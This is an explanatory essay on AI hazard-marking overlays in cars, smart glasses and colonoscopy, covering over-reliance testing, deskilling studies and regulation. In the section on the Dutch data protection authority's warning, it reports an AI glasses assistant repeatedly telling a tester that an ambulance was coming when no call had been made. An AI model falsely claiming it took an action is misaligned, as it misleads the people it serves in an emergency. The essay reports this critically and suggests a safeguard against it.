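One argument for withholding doubtful annotations is that bad ones do harm. In Monfort and colleagues' experiment, false icons made people miss more real tanks, and some of Jansen and colleagues' participants wanted to remove the unreliable pedestrian icons. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning*, an online study of 216 people by Colley, Rädler and Glimmann, found that participants rated predictions of what others would do lower than the other overlays. Participants who thought poorly of the overlay also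 tended to think poorly of the car.

However, that last finding can support the opposite conclusion. If the software really is bad at predicting what pedestrians will do, a lower opinion of it is accurate, and hiding the weak predictions would raise people's opinion of the car without making it any better.

### One pedestrian under each policy

Suppose the night display picks up a dim shape beside the kerb, 40 metres ahead. Its calibrated score gives a 30% chance that the shape is a pedestrian. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes a second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 28 metres to stop, so the driver has less than a second to find out what the shape is.

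A display that always shows confidence outlines a shape and puts "30%" beside it. The driver has to read the number, which may become 26% or 35% a moment later. The best response to any of these numbers is to look at the shape and ease off the accelerator.

A display that shows doubt only when it should change the driver's behaviour draws a bright dashed outline with no number, meaning "look here". The outline becomes solid, meaning "be ready to brake", if the score passes 80%, and disappears if the score falls below the display rule's threshold of about 14%. To prevent flicker, a solid outline could turn back into a dashed one only when the score drops below 60%.

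A display that withholds doubtful annotations might wait until the score reaches 50%. If that happens when the car is 25 metres away, the outline appears too late for the driver to stop. This would leave a driver who relied on the display worse off, but not one who saw the shape unaided.

For a rough comparison using the display rule, suppose a correct mark has a benefit of 20, a false mark has a harm of 1, and any mark takes 2 units of attention. The dashed outline then gains 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 1 − 2, or 3.3 units on average. If adding the percentage takes another half unit of attention and changes nothing the driver does, that design gains 2.8. Withholding the outline gains nothing. At a junction where the display has already outlined several people, attention is scarcer and one more mark might take 6 units, so leaving the shape unmarked would be the best choice.

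For the driver, the dashed outline is probably the best of the three, if people can learn what it means and it doesn't appear too often. Percentages make more sense when the user has time and can act on small differences, such as when comparing three possible names for a plant. A label for a nearby café can stay hidden until the glasses can identify the café with high confidence, because the wearer loses little by not seeing it.

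## Testing an overlay with the people who will use it

The case for dashed outlines on the night display depends on drivers learning what the outlines mean and still searching the rest of the road. Developers have to test the display with drivers to find out whether they do, because testing the detector alone measures only how often its marks are right.

### Choosing the comparisons

The test needs three groups of drivers. The first drives with no aid. The second has a small camera image on the dashboard with pedestrians outlined. The third sees the same outlines on the windscreen, with the same errors in the same scenes.

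Comparing the dashboard group with the unaided group shows the effect of the information, and comparing the windscreen group with the dashboard group shows the effect of putting it in the line of sight. If only the windscreen group misses more cyclists than the unaided group, the graphics over the road are probably the cause. If the dashboard group does too, drivers are probably leaving the search to the detector. A developer who tests only the windscreen display against no aid can't distinguish between these problems.

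The two displays should otherwise be as similar as possible. Fischer and colleagues' pilots had better guidance on the HUD than on the panel, which made the displays harder to compare. A dashboard picture is also smaller than the windscreen view, and its outlines are not attached to real people. A fourth group, with the same picture in a corner of the windscreen, would separate the effect of the display's position from the effect of attaching outlines to people, but it would require more drivers.

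Every group should meet four kinds of scene.

| Scene with the overlay | Example | What a comparison with the unaided group shows |
|---|---|---|
| Right mark | Outline round a pedestrian | Benefit of a correct mark |
| Wrong mark | Outline round a postbox | Displaced judgement |
| Missing mark | Pedestrian with no outline | Reliance on the display's silence |
| Unexpected unmarked hazard | Deer near an outlined pedestrian | Loss of wider awareness |

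A driver might miss the deer because the outline held their attention or because they had stopped searching altogether. To distinguish between these causes, the developer can show the deer with no outline nearby to half of the windscreen group.

### Running the test

1. Before recruiting anyone, the developer writes down the main measure, the smallest harm worth detecting and the result that would stop the release.
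2. The developer recruits drivers who resemble the buyers in age, eyesight and experience of driving at night.
3. Researchers build the scenes from the device's own footage, including its real errors at roughly their real frequency.
4. They assign drivers to the groups at random.
5. Drivers get the instructions and warnings that a buyer would get, and no others.
6. They drive through the ordinary scenes in a simulator, in mixed order.
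7. The unexpected hazard appears once, near the end.
8. Researchers then ask what the driver saw, and give out any questionnaires last.

The second step is fairly uncommon. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them tested novices.

The third step takes a lot of testing, because if 2% of marks are wrong in real use, a driver who sees 100 marks will meet only about two wrong ones. Raising the share of wrong marks to 25% would give more data, but drivers would soon learn to doubt the marks, and the test would underestimate how often buyers follow a wrong one. It is better to run longer sessions with more drivers.

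Researchers also have to decide whether to tell drivers when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half of the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which chatbot to believe. These were text conversations, but they suggest that feedback can change how drivers respond to an overlay, so a test should give drivers only the feedback they would get on the road. Drivers can recognise a postbox as they pass it, but if they and the display both miss a pedestrian, they usually never find out.

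### Measuring reliance

Suppose drivers have to decide whether each of 100 scenes contains a pedestrian, with these invented results.

| Scene | Number | Correct unaided | Correct with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right mark | 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong mark | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Missing mark | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 86 |

The average rises by six points, although drivers do half as well when a mark is wrong and a quarter worse when one is missing. Correct marks are so common that their benefit hides both losses in the average. Adding the deer as a 101st scene would lower the overlay's average by less than one point, even if every driver hit the deer.

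The developer should therefore report these measures separately.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong marks (over-reliance) | wrong marks accepted ÷ wrong marks shown | 6/10 = 60% |
| Rejection of right marks (under-reliance) | right marks rejected ÷ right marks shown | 4/80 = 5% |
| Detection of unmarked hazards | unmarked hazards noticed in time ÷ unmarked hazards shown | 6/10 = 60% |
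| Response time | time of response − time the hazard came into view | |
| Team gain | team accuracy − the higher of user-alone and system-alone accuracy | 86 − 80 = 6 points |

The detection rate in the example covers only missing outlines, which drivers know to expect. The deer needs a separate figure.

The rate at which people accept wrong marks overstates the harm, because some would have made the same mistake unaided. Unaided drivers mistook two of the ten postboxes for pedestrians, so the outlines account for about four of the six errors. Researchers disagree about how to count such cases. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the traditional approach counts any wrong answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, while a newer one includes only people who started with the right answer.

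The newer approach uses two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

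Both require people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. An outline usually appears as soon as the pedestrian does, so the driver has no first answer to record. Asking drivers for one would also make them look more carefully than usual. The unaided group's results for the same scenes are the best substitute, although they show only how often people would have been right without the outline, not which people.

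Team gain shows whether the user and the system do better together than either does alone. In the example, the system alone and the unaided drivers are each right in 80 scenes, so the team gains six points. Someone who always knew whether to believe the mark or their own eyes would have scored 96, but nobody can know that every time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore uses a fairer upper benchmark, the score from combining the information in both predictions as well as possible.

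Response times can mislead because some people never respond. If researchers leave those people out, an overlay can appear to speed up responses even when it makes a fifth of drivers fail to respond to a deer. Researchers can avoid this by counting non-responders as slower than everyone else and reporting the median.

### Why questionnaires and eye tracking are not enough

Trust questionnaires are easy to run, and the answers are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more also tended to follow its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. But a trust score cannot show whether someone followed advice they should have rejected. Monfort and colleagues' two groups reported similar trust, even though false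 icons harmed one group much more than the other.

People are also poor judges of their own awareness. In the first-aid experiment by Qu and colleagues, participants rated their awareness after each incident, and the ratings correlated at only 0.26 with what they had noticed and done.

Gaze is harder to misreport, and Qu and colleagues tested how well it predicts awareness. They analysed 60 incidents, one bleeding and one vomiting for each of the 30 people with usable data. They left out the virtual ambulance because only one of the 36 recruits tried to locate it and most thought the siren meant the trial was over. Awareness was poor in 24 of the 60.

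Their model turns seven seconds of eye movements into a network. Each point is a fixation, a pause of the eyes on one spot, and links join fixations that are close together in time or space. Using only eye movements from the 21 seconds before an incident, the model predicted whether awareness would be good or poor, and it was right 83% of the time for people whose data it had not been trained on. Always predicting "good" would have been right about 60% of the time, and a much simpler statistical model was right 76% of the time. The network model flagged 84.5% of the periods that preceded poor awareness, and about one in five of its flags was wrong.

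A headset could use such predictions to dim its graphics when the wearer seems too absorbed in them. The predictions cannot replace the unexpected hazard in a test, because the model needed real incidents to learn to recognise poor awareness. It also learned from only one task and one set of graphics. Everyone wore the headset, so the study can't show whether the graphics reduced awareness.

People can also look at something without understanding it. In five of the 24 failures, people perceived the incident but did not understand it or did not act sensibly. One person saw the blood and carried on with compressions. Eye tracking is most useful for explaining a miss that behaviour has already revealed, because a driver who never looked at the deer needs a different remedy from one who looked straight at it.

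### How many people a surprise needs

A surprise works only about once per person, because people then look for the next one. Although Qu and colleagues had told participants to watch the patient and the surroundings, good awareness was about 31 percentage points more likely in the second of the two incidents than in the first. The number of participants therefore limits the test, even if each one sees many scenes.

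Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true detection rates in two groups and *p̄* their average. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level, each group needs

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If 90% of unaided drivers notice the deer and 70% of those with the overlay do, *p̄* is 0.8 and the formula gives (1.109 + 0.460)² / 0.04, or 62 people per group, so three groups need 186. If a fifth of the data may be unusable, the developer should recruit 78 per group. Detecting smaller harms takes far more people: about 200 per group for a drop from 90% to 80%, and nearly 700 for a drop from 90% to 85%.

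A study with eight pilots, as in Fischer and colleagues' experiment, would have only four in each of two groups. With groups that small, the standard exact test gives a significant result only if everyone in one group sees the hazard and nobody in the other does. If the true detection rates were 90% and 70%, a significant result would occur in about one in 190 experiments. Having all eight pilots see the hazard would also be little evidence that pilots rarely miss it. Even if three in ten pilots would miss an airliner on the runway, all eight would see it about 6% of the time.

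Even a very small experiment can show that something is possible. Two experienced pilots failed to see an airliner in front of them, which was reason enough to investigate further. The experiment could not show how often this happens or how much of it the HUD causes. The findings on flying accuracy are firmer because each pilot flew many approaches with each display, but they still come from only eight people.

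### Weeks and months of use

A single session tests drivers only while the display is new to them. They may stare at the outlines out of curiosity, or watch the road more carefully because they don't yet trust the outlines. Both effects should fade, and after a month drivers may hardly notice a dashed outline or may have stopped checking solid ones. The developer should test some drivers on the first day and others after several weeks of use, each with a surprise they have not met before. Another group should drive for the same weeks without the display, because driving also changes with practice and the season.

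Some of the long-term drivers should then take the test with the display off, because they may have become worse at searching without it. The best-known evidence of this kind of decline comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected polyps on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

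Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of examinations without AI (145 of 648) in the three months after. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

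The fall could be explained by a loss of skill or vigilance, or by a change in the patients or working conditions. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex. But they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors were working faster. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) also thinks some differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment.

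The examinations with AI are also a reason for caution, because their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate a few months earlier, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided comparison have already become worse. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have been lower. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced the software would have helped to separate these explanations.

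A Norwegian trial with a different design found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Most of the difference between the periods before and after AI disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination.

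The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a temporary loss of vigilance could appear only in the Polish study. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points. The trial's planned sample was 688 examinations per phase in each experience group, to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the formula above gives about 1,380. A real loss of two to four points would fit both studies, although they counted different kinds of polyp.

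A three-year Japanese study of 53 endoscopists is more encouraging. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve in examinations without AI, while the rest showed no significant change. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and that improvement could mask a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say that the studies differ too much for definite conclusions.

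Doctors may also have moved their effort elsewhere. In a letter also headed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors might search less for polyps and spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their published reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

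This evidence is a reason to test whether drivers using the night display lose unaided skill, but it does not show that they will. Also, unlike with endoscopists, nobody routinely counts what drivers miss.

### Monitoring after release

Real use involves far more people and rarer situations than any test. Courier glasses can record an override whenever a courier leaves a parcel at a door other than the one the arrow marks. The override rate is ambiguous on its own, because it falls both when the arrows improve and when couriers stop checking them. The company should therefore check a random sample of deliveries against the correct addresses. It can then calculate the share of wrong arrows that couriers followed, which is the same measure of over-reliance used in the laboratory.

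Silent misses leave no override to record, so someone has to search footage in which the display drew nothing. At the strict setting described earlier, one unmarked object in 196 was a hazard, so reviewers would have to examine about 9,800 unmarked objects to find 50 misses. They can find misses faster by starting with moments when the driver braked hard or a second detector disagreed, but they still need a random sample to estimate the overall rate. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen unmarked objects contain no hazards, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

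Software can do some of the reviewing. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes a system that assesses the quality of colonoscopies from recorded footage. But an auditing system trained on the same images as the detector might miss what the detector misses, so people should also check some of the footage.

Developers should test the overlay again after every model update, because an update can raise average accuracy and still introduce errors where users have learned to rely on the display. Suppose a new detector finds 40 pedestrians that the old one missed but misses 10 that the old one found. It finds 30 more overall, but drivers have no warning that it will miss those 10. The developer should run both versions on the same footage and examine every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Some of this footage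 should be kept from the engineers so that they can't tune the detector to it. If the update changes the threshold, the look of the marks or the kinds of error, the developer should also repeat the test with drivers.

Finally, users may need to work regularly without the overlay. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling practice with the AI off and recording performance separately with and without it. These are sensible precautions, but no study described here shows that they preserve skill. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

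A delivery company could introduce the glasses at its depots in random order, so that the depots still waiting would provide the comparison that the Polish study lacked. It could then choose at random which couriers work one shift a fortnight without arrows, and after six months compare how often each group finds the right door unaided.

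## What laws and technical standards require

The rules written specifically for displays mostly cover narrow matters, such as how much of the view the graphics block or how long the driver looks away from the road. A developer may therefore be free to sell a night-driving display even if the developer's own tests show that it makes drivers miss deer. General product-safety law lets authorities order a recall once a product proves dangerous.

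### Cockpit displays

The FAA's main guidance on electronic displays in airliners, Advisory Circular 25-11B (2014), has an appendix on head-up displays (HUDs). The circular describes one acceptable way to meet the regulations, so a manufacturer may propose another. It advises that HUD symbols should not unduly interfere with the view outside, and that pilots should be able to clear them quickly.

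The circular limits how often displays may show misleading information according to how serious the consequences could be. If both pilots' main displays showed a wrong attitude (the aircraft's pitch and roll), the crew could lose the aircraft, so this failure has to be "extremely improbable". Engineers usually take that to mean no more than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can meet this limit with duplicate sensors that check one another. An object detector cannot come close, since even at its strict setting a quarter of the night display's marks were wrong, although every component was working normally.

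A binding US regulation on cockpit alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, is more relevant to false marks. It requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts and to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. It sets no maximum rate for such alerts, and neither text limits how many pilots may miss an unexpected airliner on the runway.

Aviation has one good precedent for requiring a system to report its uncertainty. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards for "required navigation performance", an aircraft on certain routes has to stay within a stated distance of its path for 95% of the flight time. Its navigation system also has to monitor its own accuracy and alert the crew when it can no longer meet the requirement. The rule works because engineers have good statistical models of satellite navigation errors, but they have no equally dependable model of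 a detector's errors on kinds of objects that were not in its training data.

### The driver's view and the driver's glances

UN Regulation 125, which Europe and Japan apply to new cars, protects the driver's forward view. Inspectors check a 180-degree zone ahead of the driver from standard eye positions. Only listed items, such as roof pillars, mirrors and wipers, may obstruct it. This geometric test can catch a bulky display housing, but a thin outline that hides almost nothing could still hold the driver's attention while a cyclist approaches. The UN group responsible for the regulation has also worked on provisions for "field of vision assistants", its term for displays that draw images within this zone.

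US guidance measures the driver's eyes instead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published voluntary guidelines for built-in devices in 2013. In one of its tests, 24 people do a task, such as entering a destination, in a driving simulator. At least 21 of them have to meet three limits:

- their glances away from the road average no more than 2 seconds;
- no more than 15% of those glances last longer than 2 seconds;
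- the glances add up to no more than 12 seconds.

These limits on time spent looking away from the road make sense for a dashboard screen, because a driver reading a menu can't see the road. They don't work for graphics displayed over the driver's view of the road. A driver who takes seven 1.9-second glances at a small camera image on the dashboard looks away for 13.3 seconds in total, which exceeds the 12-second limit. A driver who stares at an outline on the windscreen for 15 seconds and misses a deer is recorded as looking at the road the whole time, so even a 6-second limit wouldn't catch the distraction.

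Since July 2026, EU law has required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. The system tracks the driver's gaze and sounds a warning if the eyes stay on a low part of the cabin for too long, about 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. It also fails to detect when a driver is absorbed in a windscreen display, because the driver's eyes are not on that low area.

The detection response task, standardized as ISO 17488, tests a driver's attention without relying on where the driver looks. A small light or vibration comes on every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a button in response. Slow or missed responses indicate that something is occupying the driver's mind. The test could reveal an overlay that demands a lot of thought. But because the driver expects the signal, an overlay could pass and still keep people from noticing something unexpected, such as the airliner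 on the runway.

Car makers also follow ISO 21448, a voluntary standard on dangers that arise when a system works as designed but the design falls short, such as when a pedestrian detector ignores deer. The standard sets out a process for finding and reducing these dangers, including those from foreseeable misuse, and leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Medical overlays

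The most specific rule for AI annotations is probably 21 CFR 876.1520, the US regulation for software that marks suspected lesions during an endoscopy. Manufacturers must test the algorithm both alone and in clinical use. They must also measure how much the software degrades the image and how much delay the annotations add to the live video. The labelling must include performance results with confidence intervals and a warning to doctors against over-relying on the device.

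The delay and image-quality tests would transfer easily to glasses and windscreens. The warning is the weak part, because people in several experiments followed wrong marks after researchers told them that the system made mistakes. The regulation also does not require tests of whether doctors become worse at finding polyps when the software is off.

The FDA's general guidance on human factors (2016) recommends watching at least 15 people from each group of users carry out a medical device's critical tasks. A test of that size is enough to reveal common problems, such as a confusing button. But a problem that affects one user in 20 has a 46% chance of not appearing among 15 people, and the test would not detect a small rise in missed hazards.

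### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of this bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier must declare in the instructions. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy.

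These duties apply to fewer overlays than one might expect. AI that serves as a safety component of a car or an aircraft is formally high-risk, but the Act leaves those products to sectoral laws, so Articles 13 to 15 do not directly bind the maker of the night display. Legislators must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write new vehicle or aviation rules. Consumer glasses that name plants or buildings are generally not high-risk. A courier's glasses would be high-risk if the employer used them to monitor and evaluate the courier's performance, but not merely because they showed an arrow to the right door.

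Surgical overlays that contain AI are usually covered because they are medical devices that need an outside assessment. The duties for these overlays were originally due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. They do not yet apply under either schedule. For systems that monitor workers, the Commission proposed moving the start date from August 2026 to December 2027.

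None of these aviation, vehicle, medical or AI rules requires a detector's stated confidence to match its accuracy, or prescribes how an AI annotation must display uncertainty. The AI Act's requirement to declare accuracy comes closest. A supplier could meet it with a single average accuracy figure and a note that performance may be lower at night, but a driver would still not know how often outlines drawn at night are correct.

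### The Illinois ban

Illinois has taken a much simpler approach, adding "artificial intelligence smart glasses" to the electronic devices that people may not use while driving. The change is in the last section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0682*, most of which concerns number plates and vehicle registration. The state's House of Representatives passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026, according to the General Assembly's *HB4843*, and the act took effect immediately on becoming law.

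Illinois drivers may use a phone in hands-free or voice-operated mode, or while stopped in blocked traffic with the car in neutral or park. Neither exception covers smart glasses, but drivers can use them when parked on the shoulder or to report an emergency. The maximum fine is $75 for a first offence and rises to $150 for a fourth. If the offence causes a crash that seriously injures or kills someone, the minimum fine is $1,000, and the driver can be charged with a misdemeanour for an injury or a felony for a death.

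Supporters argued that wearable displays carry risks of their own. Citizen Newspaper Group's *General Assembly Passes Giannoulias Measure Targeting Emerging Distracted Driving Threats* cites more than 3,200 deaths and 315,000 injuries in the United States in 2024 in crashes involving distracted drivers. Those figures cover every kind of distraction, so they don't measure how much wearable displays add to the problem.

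The better argument for banning all use of display glasses while driving is that a partial ban would be hard to enforce. A police officer can't see what the glasses are displaying, and a driver can switch from a film to a map before lowering the window. If navigation were legal and video illegal, almost every driver would say they had been navigating. A ban on all use avoids that dispute, and legislators did not have to wait years for crash data before passing it.

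The law is harder to enforce than it looks because it prohibits using the glasses, not wearing them, and many people need the prescription lenses. An officer therefore has to establish that the glasses were in use. A ban on wearing them would solve this, but would force some drivers to carry a second pair.

The wording also leaves room for dispute. The Act does not define AI smart glasses, and its definition of a prohibited device excludes navigation systems. Another exception covers multifunction devices, such as dispatching or fleet-management systems, when the driver uses them for a purpose the section does not otherwise prohibit. A delivery company might argue that its glasses qualify, though a court could well reject that argument because the legislators plainly meant to restrict glasses.

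The main objection is that the ban imposes the same fine on a driver whose glasses outline a pedestrian as a safety cue and one whose glasses play a film. Android Authority found that the rule also appears to cover audio-only glasses, so a driver could listen to spoken directions from a phone but would be barred from hearing them through the glasses. The Act exempts devices integrated into the vehicle, so the night display could draw the same pedestrian outline that is illegal in glasses.

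There is some basis for treating glasses and built-in head-up displays (HUDs) differently. Graphics in glasses move with the driver's head, often in a narrow field of view, while a car maker can match a built-in display to the car's sensors and the driver's position. But attention capture was first a problem with fixed HUDs, so the fact that a display is built in is not evidence that it is safe.

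For now, the ban probably deprives drivers of little benefit, because most smart glasses have no display and none of the consumer products described earlier has been shown to help drivers avoid pedestrians. If that changes, legislators could keep the general ban and exempt any product that passes a test with drivers. The last of the draft clauses below is a possible basis for this.

### Detecting that the wearer is driving

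Manufacturers could also make glasses switch off in a moving car. Before the Illinois bill became law, Gizmodo noted that Meta strongly advised against using its display glasses' navigation feature in a vehicle but did not prevent it. Amazon's delivery glasses stay off until the driver has parked, which is easier to arrange when the employer controls both the glasses and the van.

Motion sensors or a phone's satellite positioning can easily measure speed, but distinguishing drivers from passengers is harder because they move at the same speed. If cars carry 1.5 people on average, a lock based on speed alone would wrongly affect one in three car occupants, as well as everyone on buses and trains. The glasses could display the question "Are you driving?", but a driver who wants to keep using them can answer no. A camera could detect a steering wheel in front of the wearer, but this would require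 more filming and a new detector with its own errors.

NHTSA faced the same problem with phones. In 2016 it proposed guidelines under which a phone would connect to the car's own screen or switch to a restricted "driver mode", but it never finalized them. A lock that people can override still helps drivers who would otherwise forget to turn the display off. Like the Illinois ban, the lock should probably let real safety warnings through once there is evidence that they work.

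### The Dutch warning

Dangerous errors also occur outside driving. *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (Leudal.nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP), which also supervises AI, advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use. The AP examined six models on sale in the Netherlands and tested two of them at length in staged situations. When a tester asked one pair for help with a resuscitation, the assistant repeatedly replied that an ambulance was already on its way, although nobody had called one.

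Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) points out that the user might then see no need to call the emergency number. The glasses also made mistakes with medicine leaflets and extreme-weather warnings, and overlooked safety warnings on toys for young children. The AP also found privacy and security faults. Most of the glasses kept filming after testers covered the recording light, and a stranger nearby could have connected to several of the models and watched their recordings.

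The AP reported no error rates, so its tests show that these failures can happen but not how often. It also withheld the models' names because it had tested only a sample. That is fair to the manufacturers of untested glasses, but it means shoppers can't avoid the pair that falsely indicated an ambulance.

Users can't check a false claim that an ambulance is coming by looking, as they can a wrong label on a plant, but the false claim is easier to prevent. Software can record whether it has placed a call, and a developer can block any statement that help is coming unless the record shows a connected call. This requires no calibration. Misread medicine leaflets are harder to prevent because the assistant has to detect when its image is too poor to read.

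The AP's advice leaves the glasses on the market, which the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom criticised in *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026). The AP's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, argued that banning everything buys some time but can't last, and that society has to learn to live with such products. The AP also sees legitimate uses for people with poor sight or low literacy. A general ban would take the glasses away from these people, who may benefit most but are also the least able to notice a wrong answer.

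### Three clauses a regulator could check

The following drafts would fill some of the gaps. The numbers are starting points for discussion.

**Calibration by condition**

> The supplier shall declare what share of marks in each style users can expect to be correct. The supplier shall test this separately for each class of object and each lighting and weather condition in which the display operates. In every case, the 95% confidence interval for the observed share shall lie within five percentage points of the declared share. The supplier shall publish the test results and the share of objects missed.

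Suppose a supplier correctly declares that solid outlines are right 85% of the time. The outlines would pass about 95% of the time if tested on 800 different objects, but only about 60% of the time if tested on 400, so the clause gives suppliers a reason to test thoroughly. The interval also has an upper limit, so a supplier can't protect itself by declaring that every mark is doubtful.

The strongest objection is that there are too many conditions to test. Three kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather, three classes of object and two styles of outline make 72 combinations. At 800 objects each, the supplier needs 57,600, including hundreds of large animals on foggy nights. Even then, an honest supplier with a 95% chance of passing each combination would pass all 72 only about once in 40 attempts. Allowing one retest of each failed combination on new footage would raise that to about five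 times in six. A supplier could also test fewer combinations and have the display switch off in the others. Merging categories would reduce testing too, but a good average would then be more likely to hide a dangerous weakness.

**Showing doubt**

> Any mark or answer that the supplier expects to be correct less than 80% of the time shall look or sound different from more certain ones, without being harder to see or hear. At least 54 of 60 new users, given only the instructions that a buyer gets, shall correctly explain what a single example means.

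The clause rules out faded outlines, which people tended to overlook. It lets the supplier use dashes, words or sounds instead, or withhold doubtful marks.

But this clause would make a feature compulsory before anyone has shown that it works. People can explain what a dashed outline means and still ignore it while driving. In one large simulator study, a constant display of uncertainty seemed to distract people without making them check the road. A stricter clause could require evidence that users reject more wrong marks without rejecting many more correct ones. Until such evidence exists for at least a few designs, this clause would be better as guidance than as law.

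**Unmarked hazards**

> Before release, the supplier shall test whether users notice an unexpected hazard that the display does not mark. An independent body shall choose the hazard and keep it secret until the test. At least 200 people shall use the display and 200 others shall not, and each shall meet the hazard once. The display fails if the 95% confidence interval for the drop in detection extends to ten percentage points or more.

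A display has about a 91% chance of passing if 90% of people notice the hazard with or without it, but only about a 2.5% chance if it lowers that share to 80%. Keeping the hazard secret prevents the supplier from training the detector on it just before the test. This clause would account for drivers who stare at an outline and miss the deer, which a glance-time limit would not.

A display could fail the test and still save lives. Suppose it helps drivers notice 20 more of every 100 pedestrians on dark roads, but makes them miss 12 more of every 100 deer. Pedestrians are far more common than deer on many roads, so keeping the display off the market could lead to more deaths. A failed test should therefore not lead to an automatic ban. The regulator could instead require the supplier to show that the benefit for marked hazards outweighs the harm, using results from the same drivers and realistic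 figures for how often each hazard occurs. This would make the regulator's judgement harder and give the supplier a reason to choose flattering figures, so the independent body should also set the figures for how often hazards occur.
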